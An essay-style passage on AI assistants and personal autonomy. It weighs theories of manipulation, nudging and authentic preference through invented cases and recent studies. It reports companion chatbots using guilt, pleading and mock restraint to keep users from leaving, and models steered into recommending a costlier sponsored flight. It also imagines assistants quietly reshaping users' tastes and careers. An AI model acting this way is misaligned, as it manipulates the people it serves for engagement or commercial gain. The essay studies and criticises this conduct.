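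Nozick's analysis requires a communicated threat and an action that the victim takes or avoids because of it, so an investigator knows what to look for. The eight months of articles and praise contain no such threat. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Situating Vulnerability* about chatbots that address users in a caring, human-like way. They think the harm usually comes from the course of a relationship, for example from many small affirmations that gradually make a delusion more coherent, and that "none of this is visible in a single response". Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often such harm occurs. But if they are right, a company could check each of its assistant's messages individually and find nothing wrong.

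If Marta agreed to walk because of a coercive threat, the threat would also be a reason to discount her agreement. After gradual influence, however, if the insurer asks her in September whether she minds walking, she will sincerely answer that she enjoys it. Danaher argued that nobody else can second-guess whether an option has made a person happy, and that users should rely on their own judgement of this to veto an assistant's influence or stop using it. That is good advice for someone who finds her assistant annoying, but it helps Marta less because she would be judging by her new tastes.

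### Three accounts of manipulation

It is harder to say whether the insurer has manipulated Marta, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They usually place it somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but not everything in between is necessarily manipulation. For example, Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* describes a mental health assistant that influences its users by appealing to social stereotypes, which is neither persuasion nor coercion but may not be manipulation either.

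Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it if she tried. The eight months of framing may well be covert, since Marta knows that the assistant sends her articles but not that it selects them for their effect on her. To be manipulation, the framing would also have to exploit a weakness, and a liking for local history is hardly a weakness. The guilt trip about her pupils is too obvious to count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that an obvious guilt trip is usually an attempt at manipulation that its author failed to hide.

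Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows the case of a father who guilt-trips his daughter by telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. She sees what he is doing and still cancels the trip. Klenk also imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She did not plan to have children, she knows how the targeting works and she tries to ignore it, yet she begins to have doubts. If manipulation had to be hidden, neither woman would count as manipulated, because both know what is being done to them. That seems wrong, because it makes manipulation depend on what the victim notices instead of what the manipulator does. Klenk fears that governments would then educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

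Zaire's case also shows that gradual influence doesn't have to be secret. She can know how a system works in general without knowing which of her doubts came from it.

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the result the manipulator aims at. In 1996 he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have their own standards, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make hers fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle widened this account in 2025 to cover pressure such as nagging, which he says also induces a mistake, because it gets people to act against their own better judgement.

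On this account, the guilt trip is clearly manipulation, because Marta does her pupils no wrong by taking the bus and her guilt is therefore excessive. The framing is harder to classify, because wanting to walk is not a mistake. Noggle could call the framing manipulation if it worked by making her far more afraid of old age than she had reason to be, but he would have little objection if it drew her attention to streets she really does find interesting, however carefully the assistant had chosen them.

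Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the earlier word suggested laziness rather than cunning. The insurer's blood-pressure message is not manipulative if the insurer sends it to show Marta why walking is good for her, but the same true message is manipulative if the insurer chose it because that wording got the most customers out of doors, and would have sent something that gave her no reasons if that had worked better.

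On this view, the framing is manipulation throughout, but so is a great deal else. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and that this is often permissible. A job applicant who wears a suit because suits make a good impression would also seem to be manipulating the interviewer. Klenk's account identifies what distinguishes the insurer's assistant from a friend who likes walking, but it leaves open whether the insurer has done anything wrong.

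### Can a program manipulate anyone?

The insurer chose the target of 10,000 steps, and the software repeated whatever was followed by more walking. Nobody at the company decided to send Marta an article about street names. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention, and on most views the software has none. The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues have examined whether machines themselves can manipulate people.

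One answer is that the insurer manipulates Marta and the assistant is its tool. Klenk distinguishes this from the idea that the technology itself manipulates her. The first description fits Marta's case well enough, since the insurer wanted her to walk and did not care how the software got her to do so. It fits less well, as does Raz's idea of independence, if nobody intended her tastes to change.

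Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at influence that is not accidental, which is a weaker requirement than intention. A program that keeps sending Marta whatever gets her outdoors does not affect her by accident, even if it intends nothing. Whether it can disregard her reasons, as Klenk's definition requires, is a separate question. A falling roof tile also takes no account of her reasons, but we don't call it careless. Unlike the tile, the program selects its messages by their effect on her, but one could still hold that only something capable of caring about reasons can be indifferent to them.

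Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book offers a way around the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks that manipulation has no strict definition, only typical features, none of them essential. These include intending to operate someone like a mechanism, exploiting psychological weaknesses and lacking transparency. The assistant might then have enough of these features to count as manipulative, though it would be a less clear case than Iago. This seems sensible, because the effect on Marta is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame.

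### Nudges and hypernudges

The map that opens on the walking route is a nudge in the sense popularized by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge changes how options are arranged and presented (the "choice architecture") so that people are more likely to pick one of them, while the others remain available. Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a canteen that puts healthy food at eye level and leaves the cake on a lower shelf. Marta can still choose the bus with one tap on her phone.

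The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify every deliberate use of it. Defenders of nudging argue that a canteen has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Susser and colleagues judge nudges one by one. They think a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people reflect, but that the canteen's arrangement plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. They add that its benefits may justify it.

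The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that software makes possible a more powerful version of the nudge, which she called the hypernudge. As Danaher describes it, the software keeps rearranging a person's options based on her past behaviour, making her much more likely to pick the one the designer prefers. A canteen has one arrangement for everybody, whereas Marta's map might open on a covered route when it rains, a quiet one after a long day at school, and a bus route when the software predicts that she is about to switch the assistant off.

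Danaher took this seriously but thought that hypernudges differ from ordinary nudges only in degree. He added that the difference seemed to be more personalisation, not outright manipulation. His first point has some merit. A shopkeeper who has known his customers for thirty years also adjusts what he shows them, and what Yeung describes could be the same skill with more data.

The second point is weaker, because a system can be both personalised and manipulative. Danaher reasoned that personalised systems often serve preferences the user has already expressed, but in Marta's case the insurer set the goal and only the means are tailored to her. If the insurer wants to exploit a weakness, knowing what she in particular finds hard to resist makes that easier.

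There is also a case that a long series of adjusted nudges differs in kind from a single nudge. The canteen's shelf stays the same if Marta walks past the fruit every day, but if she ignores the walking route, the insurer uses her refusal to adjust its next attempt. The old shopkeeper also adjusted to refusals. Critics can inspect the canteen's shelf, but no two of the insurer's customers see the same sequence of maps, and Marta's will have changed by next week. It may matter more that a single nudge works on one choice and takes her tastes as they are, while a long series can also affect the tastes she brings to the next choice. This difference in kind could still be the result of many differences in degree.

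### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

Some cases are hard to classify as either gradual influence or open pressure. People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, and the companies that make these apps generally earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what the apps do when a user tries to leave.

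Researchers tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics classed as emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is run as a public benefit corporation devoted to well-being. None of its replies used these tactics, so the technology does not make them inevitable. The audit recorded only the apps' replies, so it does not show whether anyone at the companies planned the behaviour.

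The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or carry on. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They sent 1.59 messages when it described grabbing the user's arm and said, "No, you're not going", and 0.93 when it pleaded that it needed them.

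The reply about grabbing the user's arm resembles coercion but contains no credible threat, because a chatbot cannot hold anyone's arm and the button for ending the conversation was on the screen. As with real coercion, people saw what was happening and some resented it. One answered "weirdo", and another asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, while guilt and enjoyment did not.

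The tactics also did little to change whether people wanted to leave. In about three-quarters of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they were leaving. Many people replied just to be polite. Like a threat, the pressure delayed people without removing their wish to go. It also happened at a moment that could be identified. One participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and possessive.

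By contrast, the promise of one more thing made people curious, so it did give them a new want, if only for a minute and a half. In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the replies. They found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Pleading and physical restraint made them more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it, but the appeal to curiosity, the most effective tactic, did neither.

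De Freitas and colleagues also found that the appeal to curiosity worked equally well on people who had talked to the chatbot for 5 minutes and people who had talked for 15. Neither group had time to become attached to it. A person who hears every night that her AI companion will miss her might, after some months, stop wanting to leave, and researchers would then have no goodbye to study.

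## If nobody's preferences are wholly self-made, does AI change anything?

Marta grew up on roast dinners and long novels. She didn't choose her parents, her school or the library at the end of her street, so it is hard to see how her tastes before she installed the assistant were any more her own work than her tastes now. Danaher's main reply to Krakauer and Morozov was that people's preferences and beliefs are "never of our own making".

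Danaher argued that culture and circumstance determine which projects people consider important and which options they have. Thaler and Sunstein had pointed out, in defence of nudging, that no arrangement of options is neutral. Danaher applied this to a whole society, whose institutions always favour some options over others. In his view, AI assistants change none of this. People notice them because they are new, but that doesn't make them more dangerous than older influences. He concluded that a critic who thinks AI poses a special threat has to find something especially troubling about who is behind the influence and what they want, or about how it works.

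It is hard to dispute that everyone's preferences have outside causes. As Cavalli recounts in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis dismissed the idea of a person free of all outside influence as "a philosophical fantasy". But the preferences of someone who grew up in a cult also have outside causes, and few people would accept that as a defence of the cult.

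Danaher doesn't use the point that way, since he lets the critic appeal to source and manner. But he asks a lot of the critic, who must give reasons to think that AI assistants are "radically different from what has gone before". An influence can be objectionable without being new. If a village priest once talked Marta's grandmother out of going to university by playing on her fears, that precedent wouldn't make it any better for an assistant to do the same to Marta. We can compare AI with the past to learn whether matters have got worse, but not whether they are acceptable.

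Castoriadis thought of autonomy as an ongoing process. On that view, it matters less where Marta's taste for long novels came from than whether she could later examine and drop it. An assistant would threaten her autonomy if it made that harder.

### Who is behind the influence?

Danaher took seriously two worries about who makes AI assistants. Most come from for-profit companies, and there are few such companies (he named Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple). He gave three reasons for staying fairly calm. Churches and states used to have at least as much power over people's options. If a few well-known companies control the technology, the public knows whom to hold responsible for abuses. And people who dislike the big companies can use smaller tools.

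The first reason still holds. For centuries the Church restricted what ordinary Europeans could do, and no chatbot company can punish people for ignoring it. But Danaher also thought that modern influences were more varied, which is less true now. In 2018 Marta might have used separate apps for recipes and news, made by companies with different aims, but now she uses a single assistant for both.

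How concentrated the chatbot market is depends on what one counts. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers six chatbots, which had 76 billion sessions between them in September 2026. But in June, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported that people were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. On either figure, one company's change to one product can affect a huge number of people. According to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

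Danaher's second reason assumes that somebody exposes the abuse. Anyone can buy a newspaper and check what it printed, but people don't see one another's chats. Emma Lurie and three other researchers had to create 91 simulated accounts to find out who sees advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The news site 404 Media ran its own advertisements there to learn how the targeting worked. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered some of 404 Media's questions but didn't say whether it scrambles the raw email addresses and phone numbers that advertisers upload.

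Concentration did help here, because there was one system to test and one company to question. But both investigations concerned labelled advertisements. To detect a slight slant in a chatbot's answers, researchers would first have to work out what a fair answer looked like.

Danaher's examples of smaller tools included Romantimatic, an app that reminded people to text their partners, and Bro App, which texted a man's girlfriend for him so he could spend more time with his friends. He noted that such apps come and go. People now use general chatbots for the same purpose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes users who asked for ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with instructions on when to send them.

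People who object to a company's motives can still go elsewhere, but most may not bother. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 users of AI answer services said they would keep using free versions with ads, and 6% said they would pay instead. These are only stated intentions from one consultancy's panel.

### Advertising inside the conversation

When Danaher wrote about profit-seeking companies, he could only guess how they might use a conversation to sell things. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the service covered 89 countries.

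ChatGPT shows ads to people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, counted ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* reports ads in roughly 26% of American desktop conversations in June. Both figures could be right, since a conversation often contains several responses.

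Suppose Marta asks ChatGPT for a quick dinner idea. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the software turns the context of the chat into search queries and numerical representations to find possible ads. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. Advertisers compete in an auction based on relevance as well as price, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. Microsoft and Google also sell ads around AI answers, while Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of them.

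OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot read the chats. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* adds that in the first American test, no ads appeared near conversations about health, mental health or politics. If OpenAI keeps to this, ChatGPT would explain the road charge to Marta the same way however much carmakers spent on advertising.

A company could make a different choice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 language models acting as assistants. The researchers, acting as the company running the assistant, gently steered the models towards a sponsored flight, and most models recommended it even though it cost about twice as much. This shows what the models will do if instructed, but it isn't evidence that any company has given them such an instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* also offers users a defence: a prompt of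 about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) that asks for a table. It defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table is useful for comparing fares, but it would be less useful for helping someone work out whether she still likes novels.

Labelled advertisements are also a familiar kind of influence. Marta knows that the pasta sauce brand under her recipe paid to be there, as she would if she saw it on a bus shelter. The chatbot company's incentive is more worrying than any single advertisement. OpenAI headed one part of its August announcement "Where decisions take shape". Advertisers pay to reach people while they are making up their minds, so a company that sells this access earns more if people bring more of their decisions to its chatbot.

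### A parent, a newspaper and an assistant

Danaher discussed only one manner of influence, the hypernudge. He did not consider the privacy of the exchange, and he treated the reach of large companies as a question about who holds power. The table compares these features across three possible influences on Marta.

| | Parent | Newspaper | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Close, from years of living together | Little, as readers get the same edition | Close, if it can use her earlier chats |
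| Updating | Every day | Slow, through sales and letters | During the chat, and whenever the company changes the model |
| Who can see the exchange | The family | Anyone who buys a copy | Usually only the user and the company |
| People reached | A few children | Thousands or millions | Up to hundreds of millions or more |
| Disagreement | Frequent | Depends on the reader | Often little, unless the user asks for it |

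Almost none of an AI assistant's features is new on its own. Even the combination has a rough precedent in Catholic confession, which was private, fitted to the individual, and organised by one institution across a continent. But a priest could not adjust his wording based on what had worked on millions of other people, and he had to teach a doctrine that outsiders could read and dispute.

The combination of close personalisation and enormous reach is what makes the assistant unusual. A mother with a horror of debt may pass it on to two children, who then meet people whose mothers had no such horror. If a newspaper campaigns for a road charge, opponents can quote it and answer it. An assistant that leaned slightly towards road charges could do so in everyone's conversations at once, in different words each time, and opponents would have no text to reply to. If it changed the mind of one ChatGPT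 user in a thousand, that would be 1.2 million people. (The rate is invented. What researchers have measured is a matter for a later section.)

A chatbot's wide reach also has advantages. Researchers can put the same question to it ten thousand times, which they could not do with someone's mother, and a company that finds a bias can correct it for everybody. Chatbots offer some privacy too, since Marta can ask about a religious doubt or an embarrassing symptom without her neighbours hearing of it. But Wang and Shafiq point out in *Tracking Conversations* (2026) that the contents of chats can be unusually sensitive and that advertising gives providers a reason to track what users do.

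The last row of the table comes from the philosopher Regina Rini, who argues in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (2023) that people become autonomous partly by dealing with others who make demands and expect reasons. Companies design chatbots to do as they are told and to avoid giving offence, and Rini fears that people who get used to ordering them about will gradually lose some of their self-control. Krakauer, by contrast, worried about users who let the software decide. Rini's claim is a prediction, and she offers no measurements. Still, it points to a real difference between chatbots and good parents. Good parents often say no and hope that their children will eventually manage without them, whereas a company that depends on subscriptions or advertising has little reason to hope that its users will.

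A chatbot may interfere with autonomy less than other software in one respect, because Marta at least knows when she has asked it for advice. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* observes that people usually ask a chatbot for a recommendation, whereas a video site makes recommendations without being asked.

### Can users trust their own verdict?

Danaher advises users to rely on their own judgement of whether an assistant makes them happy. He draws on a distinction by Hare and Vincent: people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, but nobody knows better than they do whether a past choice has done so. Marta may have been wrong in January to expect to enjoy the meal plans, but by November she is the best judge of whether she does.

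But the assistant may have changed her standards as well as what she eats for dinner. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that approval is a poor guide. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the chat could distort the user's beliefs or the user was handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions. When users chose to submit feedback, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where this potential was rated moderate or severe. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me".

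Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers mostly rated what a conversation might lead to, because they could seldom see what the user did next. They did not show that the people who regretted their messages were the ones who had given a thumbs-up. They also acknowledged that the high ratings might reflect a robust desire to defer.

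In an experiment at Lund University that Cavalli describes, participants chose the most attractive of several faces, and the researchers then handed them a face they had not chosen. Most didn't notice the switch and explained why they had picked that face. This should make us suspicious of people's explanations for their choices, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about whether they are happy. Danaher's claim concerned only happiness, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but the claim also can't settle whether Marta's autonomy is intact.

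Danaher's best answer would be to concede this and ask who else should judge. Anyone who overruled Marta would also be judging by standards that other people had shaped, and would be replacing her values with their own, which Sharma and colleagues consider disempowering when an AI does it. Marta can also check her verdict by putting the assistant away for a month, rereading a novel she used to love, or talking to her sister, who remembers what she was like. The people who wrote "it wasn't me" had found some standpoint from which to reject what they had done. To leave Marta with no such standpoint, an assistant would have to change nearly all her standards, and she has a job, a family and decades of earlier tastes to weigh against its influence.

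A twelve-year-old who has talked to an assistant since she learned to read has far fewer earlier tastes to draw on, and a lonely man whose only confidant is a chatbot may have nobody to remind him of his earlier tastes. Regret is also expressed only by people whose judgement recovered, and nobody has counted the people whose judgement did not.

### Habits that nobody chose

Danaher also answered critics who object that AI assistants let people act without thinking, arguing that people already do. An experienced driver, unlike a learner, changes gear without thinking about it, which psychologists call automaticity. Danaher imagined his partner saying "I love you" and himself saying it back by reflex. If letting an app send those words is wrong because nobody consciously means them at that moment, the reflex seems just as wrong. Yet critics of such apps seldom object to habits. He called this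 the paradox of internal automaticity.

Danaher considered three ways a critic could respond to the paradox. She could accept that unthinking habits are bad too, but then her complaint is about thoughtlessness and only incidentally about AI. She could say that people control their habits better than they control a company's software. Danaher doubted this, because culture also instils habits that serve other people's purposes, such as automatic deference to social superiors. Finally, she could favour habits because they have deeper biological and cultural roots, but he thought this would not satisfy anyone who wanted a justification. He concluded that the paradox weakens some objections to AI assistants but does not defeat them.

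Bauer and Dubljević (2019), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, deny that internal and external automaticity are equivalent. They argue that a large amount of the internal kind is essential to our sense of autonomy and good for us, and that the same isn't true of the external kind. People approve of some of their automatic habits on reflection, and others come from socialisation or evolution. An assistant can serve quite different purposes. In Bauer and Dubljević's example, a driver called Robin trusts an assistant's directions, but the assistant might choose a route to fulfil a contract with a business along the way.

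These arguments are persuasive about Robin, whose own sense of direction could not have entered into a contract. Marta's case is harder because her liking for short histories, which began with the assistant, is now in her head, and she would keep it even if she lost her phone. Gradual influence turns something external into something internal. If habits deserve protection simply because they are internal, her new taste deserves it as much as her old one. If they deserve it because of how they formed, we have to return to where the influence came from and how it worked.

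Some theorists now treat AI software as part of how people think. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shaw and Nave describe AI as a third system that can supplement or replace both intuition and deliberation, and that they call the result "cognitive surrender". On this view, it would be even harder to say which of Marta's habits are internal.

### How an assistant could make people more autonomous

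Even if every environment shapes people, some must leave them freer than others, and an assistant could help create a better one. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that people short of money, food or time concentrate on what they lack and do worse at other mental tasks. An assistant that handled forms and timetables could free some of that mental capacity. OpenAI makes a similar case for advertising, which helps pay for a free service that more than a billion people can use. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but a free assistant does matter most to people who can't afford an accountant or a tutor. They may also see more of the ads, since Lurie and her colleagues found that lower-income users were more likely to be shown them.

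Assistants can also widen people's options. Marta's local library had a few shelves of fiction, mostly by authors from her country. A chatbot can suggest a Hungarian novel, explain the history she needs to follow it and find her a translation. Whether this improves her options depends on what the chatbot suggests and whether she ever looks beyond its suggestions.

A record of past choices can reveal habits that people would otherwise miss. Danaher's budgeting software made him more aware of what he was spending. Similarly, an assistant could tell Marta that she has read 31 short histories and no novels since March, and that it recommended only two novels in that time. Her friends might have noticed the change, but they couldn't have given her those figures.

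A chatbot can also help Marta reflect, depending on how she uses it. The Cosmos Institute distinguishes technology that augments human judgement from technology that arranges people's options, imitates their judgement or replaces it. If Marta writes her own argument for the road charge and asks for the three best objections, the chatbot augments her judgement. If she asks it what to think, it imitates her judgement. The institute calls language models "augmentative in theory but often simulative in practice". Bauer and Dubljević allow that a program for ethical advice could prompt people to think about their own thinking, but worry that this might make people less spontaneous.

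So far this argument is mostly about what assistants could do, and it also depends on who uses the record and for what. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that OpenAI asks users before personalising their advertisements and, if they agree, draws on their ChatGPT activity, including the context of their conversations. The same history that could show Marta how her reading had changed could therefore also help determine which book advertisements she sees.

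## How could one tell whether a changed preference is still one's own?

Marta could see from a reading record that she had moved from novels to histories, but not whether the new taste was her own. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a preference is authentic, most of them long before chatbots existed. The tests are easier to compare on a change that matters more than what Marta reads.

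Ines, an imaginary hospital nurse, starts talking to an AI assistant in January, usually after a late shift. She says she wants to stay in nursing until she retires, and she asks for help coping with a badly run ward. In February she describes how she reorganised the drugs cupboard, and the assistant praises her talent for management. After that, when she complains about the rota, the assistant tends to mention what people with her talent earn in business. It seldom brings up other nursing jobs. In July she applies for a business degree. She now wants a career with a company that sells medical equipment, and she is glad she changed her mind.

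### Does she approve of wanting it?

According to the theories that grew out of cases such as Frankfurt's unwilling addict, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, quotes a version from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

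Ines passes this test easily. She wants the business career, is glad that she wants it, and has no mixed feelings. Frankfurt thought this was enough, at least for moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that if a person's desires are well enough integrated to be really his, "it makes no difference" how he came to have them.

But her higher-order preferences may have changed too. In January Ines was proud of not caring about money. By July she thinks her pride was an excuse for lacking ambition. If the conversations produced both the wish to leave and her approval of it, her approval is poor evidence that the wish is hers.

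Marilyn Friedman had made this objection with a different example, which Colburn discusses. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Dworkin's standard favours her wish to be obedient, but her reluctance to wash the dishes looks more like her own. Adding another level of judgement doesn't help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, critics reply that each higher judgement would need the same test as the desire below it, which leads to an infinite regress.

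Requiring approval may also be too strict. People don't approve of plenty of traits that are authentically theirs. If Ines were slightly ashamed of her new ambition, it could still be hers.

### Would she disown it if she knew how it arose?

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, began by conceding that no one is self-made, a point Danaher later made in reply to Krakauer and Morozov. Christman then proposed judging a desire by how it developed. According to Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, Christman counted a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her self-reflection also had to be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

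We could apply this test to Ines by imagining that we had shown her, in March, a list of everything the assistant had praised, mentioned and left out. Her desire passes the test if she would have shrugged and carried on, but fails if she would have deleted the app. She needn't have seen such a list, so she doesn't lose her autonomy merely because she hadn't thought about the matter.

*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes Christman's revised version of the test, from 2009. A value or commitment is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on it in light of the history that produced it, with nothing distorting her reflection. To be alienated from it is to feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

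Suppose the log of their conversations shows that Ines raised the subject of pay herself, that she had resented the hospital for years, and that the assistant mostly asked her questions. She would probably recognise the change as her own. Now suppose that a business school was paying the assistant's developer for each new student, and the developer had tuned the assistant to steer tired users towards the school's courses. Ines might be furious to learn this. Christman's test can distinguish the two cases, but the endorsement test cannot, because her desire and her gladness in July are the same in both.

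Quante complains that Christman never settled how alienated someone must feel before her decision no longer counts as autonomous. Ines might read the log, feel embarrassed and a little used, and still send off her application. If any unease counts, few adults have made an autonomous decision. But almost everyone would pass a test that looked only for deep alienation, because Christman says the deeply alienated person cannot even present "a minimally settled sense of herself" to other people. Quante would prefer to presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a specific reason for doubt. That seems a sensible way for Ines's friends to treat her, and the payments from the business school would be such a reason.

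Colburn is more precise about which histories should cause concern. He calls an influence covert if it could explain a person's preference only if it were hidden from her. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience start to want some. They think they want it because ice cream is delicious. If the manager tells them about the frames, the desire may remain, but its explanation has to change. They either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or reject the desire and experience it as an unwanted craving.

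Ines explains her changed preference by saying she is good at organising and wants regular hours. If an outsider who had read the whole log would give the same explanation, there was no covert influence. The influence would be covert if the assistant mentioned salaries only when she was exhausted, because she argued back when she was rested, and if this worked only as long as she didn't notice. In practice, she had hundreds of exchanges with the assistant over six months, and nobody could say which of them changed her preference. Colburn also leaves open whether a preference free of covert influence is therefore independent. Klenk argued that even an obvious guilt trip can be manipulation.

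### Values installed overnight

The best-known argument that history matters uses a far more extreme case than hers. Mele describes a woman who became exceptionally kind through hard work. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. She could wholeheartedly endorse what she does, but many people feel she isn't responsible for it.

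Mele concludes from this that a responsible person must lack a history of the wrong kind, but needn't have one of the right kind. He gives the example of Athena, an imaginary being who springs into existence with beliefs and values. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, although she has no past. Similarly, Ines wouldn't have to show where her ambition came from, though a critic could still challenge it by showing that it has the wrong kind of history.

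His formal condition for lack of responsibility doesn't fit Ines well. It covers people whose values manipulators have "suddenly and radically transformed", and whose old values ruled out even a desire to do what they then did. Ines changed over six months, she opened the app herself each evening, and a nurse can surely imagine wanting a career in business. But the condition identifies only some of the people who are not responsible, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that her preference is her own. The slowness of the change doesn't prove it either. In February she could have objected on the basis of her old values, but by May those values had shifted.

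According to *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame*, how someone acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility, although forced manipulation clearly wrongs its victim. If Ines resigns without notice and leaves the ward short of staff, her colleagues can reasonably blame her even if a company was wrong to steer her. So showing that she is responsible for leaving would not settle whether her wish to leave was authentic.

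### Sour grapes and missing options

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit the options they have. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, not because of how they taste.

Ines may have done something similar. In April she hears that her hospital has stopped recruiting, and she gives up on the daytime job on the children's ward she had wanted for years. In June she tells her sister that children's nursing is sentimental drudgery. By Elster's standard, this new dislike isn't autonomous, and if it helped make business attractive, her ambition may not be autonomous either.

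Elster had no objection to people knowingly adapting their preferences, which he called character planning. Ines would be an example if she had told herself that the job was out of reach and that she had better learn to enjoy something else. Colburn thinks the contrast is right but that Elster never found a principled basis for it. The basis can't be that one process is conscious and the other isn't, since hardly anyone becomes hungry or sleepy on purpose. Colburn's answer is that the fox's preference has a covert explanation. If the fox realised that he had downgraded the grapes because they were out of reach, he couldn't go on disliking them for that reason, whereas a character planner knows exactly why she has changed.

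Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, objects that philosophers have dismissed many adaptive preferences that are fully rational and worth pursuing. He has a point, since someone who fails the entrance exam for medical school, stops wanting to be a surgeon and comes to love nursing needn't be deceiving herself. Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not she ever reflects. This raises the problem with endorsement again, because a fox who has really convinced himself that he doesn't want the grapes might endorse that preference too.

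Software makes these cases harder, because it can determine which options a person thinks she has. Prunkl applied Christman's test to recommender systems. A person who keeps seeing a filtered selection may adapt her preferences to it, and she usually cannot change the filtering or see what it left out. Prunkl therefore argues that the filtering itself is one of the factors that distort reflection. Her example is a member of an ethnic minority in the United States whose feeds mostly show products, videos and songs that reflect white American culture. This person may become alienated, or her preferences and self-image may change.

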